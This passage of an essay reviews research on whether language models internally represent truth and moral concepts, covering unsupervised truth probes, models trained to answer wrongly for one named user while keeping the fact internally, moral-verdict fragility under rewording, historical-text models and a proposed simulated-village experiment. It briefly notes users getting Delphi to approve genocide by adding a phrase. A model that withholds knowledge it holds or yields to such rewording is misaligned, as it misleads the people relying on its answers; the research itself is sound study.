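Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction for truth without telling their method which statements were true. They wrote out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activity for both. They subtracted the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the words themselves would matter less. Then they fitted a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

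[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises a probe that fails to distinguish between the two versions by giving both 50%.

On ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. A further test is more relevant to the two readings. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The referent reading predicts that internal activity will follow the fact in this way even when the answers go wrong. But the wrong answers misled few of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

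No term in the formula refers to truth, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms are then zero for every question, so this probe scores the same as one that follows the truth. Which probe the method finds depends on which property is most prominent in the model's activity.

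Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews that the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. The probes' accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In the next experiment, they described Alice in the text as an expert whom everyone copied, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

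In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. She sorted short texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes that were fitted with the formula predicted her wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Two other methods that used no labels still mostly gave the correct topic.

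These results are a problem for the search method, but they do not show that the models lacked a representation of the truth. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activity, positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups within the groups for Alice's opinion, which is consistent with a model that represents both the review's sentiment and her opinion. It is also unclear whether the model represented Alice's belief, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text. They nevertheless expect better methods to face the same difficulty, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs could be consistent enough to pass for the truth, which would extend the human simulator problem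 from one human to many.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. With sums, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted probes to the models' activity on Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's. If the activity followed only the answer the model was about to give, the probes should have reproduced Bob's mistakes.

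The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues recovered only 15% on those hard questions when it was trained on everyone's examples, as its designers intended.

This is good evidence that a model can keep the fact while giving someone else's mistaken verdict. It is weaker evidence about where the fact came from, because these models also learned to give Alice's correct answers, whereas the townspeople have no one to give them correct answers about the servants.

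Probes for "true" may pick up wording that happens to go with true statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier that sees only the words. Trained on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations. Published probes of two Llama 2 models scored 96% and 99% on the same test, so wording does not explain their success.

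But the truth direction a probe finds depends on the layer, the task and the instructions given to the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements. Probes of early layers got the negated statements almost entirely backwards, and only probes of the middle layers handled both kinds. Directions for the truth of arithmetic appeared in still later layers, and probes carried over badly to tasks that required several steps. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study that similarly concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness, each tied to a type of task.

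For simple facts, the evidence suggests that models represent more than what the current speaker would say, but it does not support a single internal measure of truth. None of these experiments tested claims about whether an act was cruel or unfair, and most used facts that well-informed people agree on. For facts like the location of Paris, a probe that tracked expert opinion would score as well as one that tracked truth.

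### Rewording that should make no difference

Tests of moral judgement have mostly examined answers. Delphi, a 2021 system, is the best-known attempt to train a model directly on people's moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents it as a descriptive model, which learns what people judge instead of starting from moral principles. According to *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023), it was trained on 1.7 million judgements and was about 92% accurate. It could distinguish killing a bear from killing a bear to save your child.

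Distinguishing the two bears shows that a relevant change affects the verdict, but not that irrelevant changes leave it unchanged. Delphi's designers claimed that it was remarkably robust to small alterations, but after they put it online, users found that it would approve of genocide if they added "if it makes everybody happy". Happiness often does matter morally, and Delphi may have learned from ordinary cases that making people happy is good, but few of the people whose judgements it learned from would have extended that pattern to genocide.

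*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi's designers confused describing ethics with doing it. A description of people's judgements should contain conflicts, since people disagree, but a system that answers "it's wrong" seems to take a side. The 92% figure is ambiguous in the same way, because it measures agreement with usage whether or not that usage is right.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested rewording more systematically. They took 2,939 accounts of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, changed how each was told or how they asked for a verdict, and recorded how often the verdicts of four models changed.

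| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark by the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than repetition did, which is evidence against the idea that these models respond only to exact strings of words. But moving the instructions changed more than a fifth of verdicts, even though it adds nothing morally relevant. The figure for prompts without instructions is harder to interpret, because the models often gave advice and blamed nobody, and another model had to classify what they wrote.

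Changes of viewpoint may also be more relevant than they look. In one account, a man questions his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. He did the same thing about the tea in both versions, but a reader might well take his confidence as evidence of how he treats her and also switch to blaming him.

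The usage reading predicts that a model's verdicts will change about as much as people's do, so testing it requires giving people the same edited stories. Without that comparison, a figure of 24.3% could mean either that the models failed to learn human usage or that they learned it very well.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested models on dilemmas about which people a car with failed brakes should spare. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", one small Llama 2 model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. No theory of cruelty or fairness depends on such labels, and probably no human community's usage does either. The models did much better in cases without a dilemma, so the result suggests that the apparent preferences were an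 artefact of the format, not that the models had no value concepts.

### Competence and imitation

A model could give a steady verdict on the wrong basis. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Their main worry about current tests is what they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes their point as the concern that a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

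*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further difficulties. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The second is particularly awkward here. A model that condemns beating servants when it writes as a reformer and approves of it when it writes as a squire may understand both characters very well. Consistency tests would count the difference between its answers against its competence, although the causal argument predicts that difference.

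In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it needs more information. They criticised earlier tests for using scenarios that already highlight what matters. Noticing missing information seems especially useful for testing hidden harms. A model that asks what happened to the boy after the door closed treats the observers' approval as incomplete evidence. But asking this doesn't prove that the model represents cruelty, because the training data contains such questions from careful people.

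Comparing a model's internal responses to different prompts could narrow this down. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares pairs such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally" with pairs about etiquette, prudence and taste that have the same ending. A component that responds equally to all of these may be responding to the word "morally" or to norms in general. Testing components on the pairs used to find them makes their effects look larger than they are, so the comparison needs new pairs.

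### Moral views that later changed

Researchers can use models trained only on old text to test what happens when a community's views change. Several such models now exist, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. Researchers have published few results about morality from these models.

The largest model on the list, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned questions from old opinion polls into sentences for it to complete. To complete one of them, Talkie has to give a verdict, with a reason, on a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. They then had 240 people in Britain and the United States try to predict the verdicts of either Talkie or a current model.

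People who had interacted with Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With the current model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Many participants evidently found Talkie's judgments worse than they had expected of the period. But Yakura and colleagues had chosen one completion for each sentence, partly because it was clear and guessable, and they say that the experiment does not establish what people believed at the time.

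*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a plainer case, in which two Polish models trained on pre-1918 text continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" like a newspaper column. The smaller model produced the antisemitic stereotype of the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the larger wrote in the style of demographic analysis, with invented statistics. This is only one prompt, and it named the topic. A neutral opening produced a birth notice.

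Both results fit the usage reading, but the referent reading also predicts that a model trained on old text will write old opinions. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell the two readings apart. They could train a probe on acts that people condemned both in 1930 and today, such as robbing a widow, and on acts that people accepted in both periods. They could then apply it to the firing of a teacher because she had married. If the referent reading is right, the probe might group the firing with the robbery even where Talkie writes text defending it.

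A positive result would still be ambiguous. Feminists were writing before 1930, so the model may have represented what a minority already said, as a use theorist would expect. The test also assumes that the later view is correct. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions more generally that modelling a period's texts may not produce a model of the minds that wrote them, since the written record is a biased sample of what people did.

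### Situations nobody has described

The AI safety researcher Robert Miles doubts that present use determines how a concept applies in strange enough situations. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* is about systems like the one that guards the diamond, which learn from questions with objective answers so that nobody has to teach them human values. Miles argues that values can't be left out this way, because when people meet a situation that contradicts their picture of the world, they revise their concepts according to what they care about. Data that leave out values by design therefore can't determine how people would extend even an apparently factual concept.

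For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped at about the same time, so a record of who people called "dead" would not have shown which of the three mattered. Ventilators then made it possible for a person's heart to keep beating after their brain had permanently stopped working. To decide whether such a patient was dead, people considered what a life is worth without any prospect of consciousness, what families could bear, and whether surgeons could take organs for transplant.

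A good enough model of people should be able to predict the revision too. This is a strong reply to Miles's claim as applied to language models, because their data include values. Text from before ventilators, for example, contains a great deal about grief, souls, consciousness and the duties of doctors.

The reply is limited, because even knowing everything about how people would extend a word doesn't settle which extension is right. Suppose 100 similar panels consider the ventilator case, and 70 decide the patient is dead and 30 that he is alive, depending on which arguments they happen to hear first. A perfect model of the panels would give a 70% chance that a panel decides he is dead. A use theorist would say the concept left the question open. Someone who thinks "dead" already had a definite referent would say some of the panels were mistaken, but the prediction doesn't show which ones.

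Miles is right that a record of present verdicts does not settle what a word applies to, and the reply is right that text contains more than verdicts. Both points apply even more strongly to a word like "cruel", whose application depends on values from the start. A model can learn a lot from what people now say about cruelty to animals, children and prisoners, and use it to predict what they would say about a new kind of creature. But if their answer would depend on how they first encountered the creature, a better model could only estimate the odds of each answer more accurately.

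Historical models could test the predictive part of the reply. Researchers could describe the ventilator patient to a model trained only on text up to 1930, ask what people would decide after long discussion, and compare its answer with what people actually decided. One correct answer would be weak evidence, but with 20 such cases and two options in each, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

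### Growth in capability

If models acquire referents gradually, their internal measure of the fact should diverge from their measure of the verdict as they improve. There is little comparative evidence so far. *How High Is 0.6?* includes a comparison of Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 7% on "smaller than" statements in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. The smaller model's probe got almost all the answers backwards, probably because it followed the order of the numbers. The larger model's probe did not reverse the answers in this way, but it did little better than chance.

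Even models that reason at length before answering depended on presentation in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the question changed. QwQ-32B, which rechecked its reasoning most often, was also the least stable. These models, like the four in the main study, are well behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

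Growth might also have the opposite effect. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao imagines a highly capable system that uses most of its machinery to model the world in concepts unlike ours, and a separate part, with more human categories, to predict people. As such a system improved, researchers would find it easier to read from it what people would call cruel, but harder to tell whether anything in its own model of the world corresponded to cruelty. Rising scores on present tests don't rule this out, because present models may not have reached the point where their own concepts diverge from the human ones.

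### What no present test can show

Mallen and colleagues could write an answer key for Bob's sums without relying on anyone's opinion. But well-informed people have to write any answer key for cruelty, just as they have to write the list of concealed acts, so no present test can distinguish a model that represents cruelty from one that represents those people's judgement.

Present tests also cannot refute the view that use is all there is to a value concept. Suppose a probe classed the beaten servant with the beaten horse before anyone in the town had changed their mind. A use theorist could answer that the town's own standards of argument already implied this, and that the probe had found a part of the town's practice that nobody had yet acted on. The use theorist and the defender of the referent reading would predict the same result but disagree about what to call it.

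### A village whose judges err in a known way

Researchers can avoid the problem of the answer key by building a world in which they decide the facts. Suppose they simulate a village whose language includes an invented word, "vask", so that a model's knowledge of English can't help it. An act is vask if it distresses the victim and the person doing it doesn't care. The village judges try to apply this rule but make three kinds of mistake. They approve of whatever happens indoors because they never see it, they don't count servants as victims, and they condemn everything the miller does because they dislike him.

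Vask acts would also have effects that do not depend on the judges. A victim avoids the culprit afterwards, but a horse that the blacksmith hurts while treating its hoof, and which he tries to calm, doesn't avoid him. The simulation would turn these events into a large number of short stories, and small transformers would learn to predict the next word with no other training. Three versions of the village would separate the explanations:

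- In the first, the stories contain the acts and the judges' verdicts, but not what the victims do later.
- In the second, they also contain the victims' later behaviour.
- In the third, judges sometimes withdraw a verdict, either because they learn what happened indoors or because someone points out that servants suffer too.

Five transformers for each village, each with a different random starting point, would be enough for a first test.

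The researchers would then fit two probes to each model's activity, one for whether an act was vask and one for whether the judges condemned it. To keep the two properties separate, the examples would contain equal numbers of all four combinations: vask and condemned, vask but approved (indoor cruelty), not vask but condemned (the miller's harmless acts), and not vask and approved. None of these examples would involve servants. The important measurement would be how the first probe classifies the beating of a servant.

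A probe can also combine features that the model never combines, such as distress and indifference. To check for this, the researchers would fit a third probe to a rule that has no effect on anything in the village, such as that an act causes distress and happens on an odd-numbered day. If the probe for vask acts did no better than this one, it would be no evidence that the model represents them as a category. Steering would provide a further check. Pushing the model's activity along the direction for vask acts should make it predict that the victim will avoid the culprit, without changing what it predicts the judges will say about acts indoors. Pushing along the direction for verdicts should change the predicted verdicts on those acts without changing whether the model predicts avoidance.

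In the first village, neither reading gives much reason to expect a separate measure of the fact, because it would help the model only with the verdicts. In the second, the usage reading predicts that the probe for vask acts will do no better than the probe for the useless rule, or will fail on servants. The referent reading predicts that it will do better than that probe and also succeed on servants, because avoidance makes it useful for the model to treat the servant and the horse alike.

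That would show that the model represents the fact, but not that it connects the fact with the word. To test the connection, the researchers could introduce a visitor who, according to the stories, has seen everything, and measure the probability the model assigns to her saying "vask". The usage reading predicts a high probability for beatings indoors, because the judges would also say "vask" if they had seen them, but a low probability for beatings of servants. A high probability for servants in the second village, where no judge had applied the word to them, would be strong evidence for the referent reading. In the third village, a use theorist would also expect a high probability, because some judges had already corrected themselves.

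The main difference between this design and that of Mallen and colleagues is that this one has no equivalent of Alice, since no speaker in the first two villages always applies the word correctly. The design's weakness is that "vask" has a short definition, which makes the task too easy if McDowell is right that non-evaluative terms can't capture what cruel acts have in common. In that case, the researchers could replace the definition with an irregular list of 500 kinds of act that all make victims keep away, and measure how many stories a model needs before it treats acts on the list as one category.
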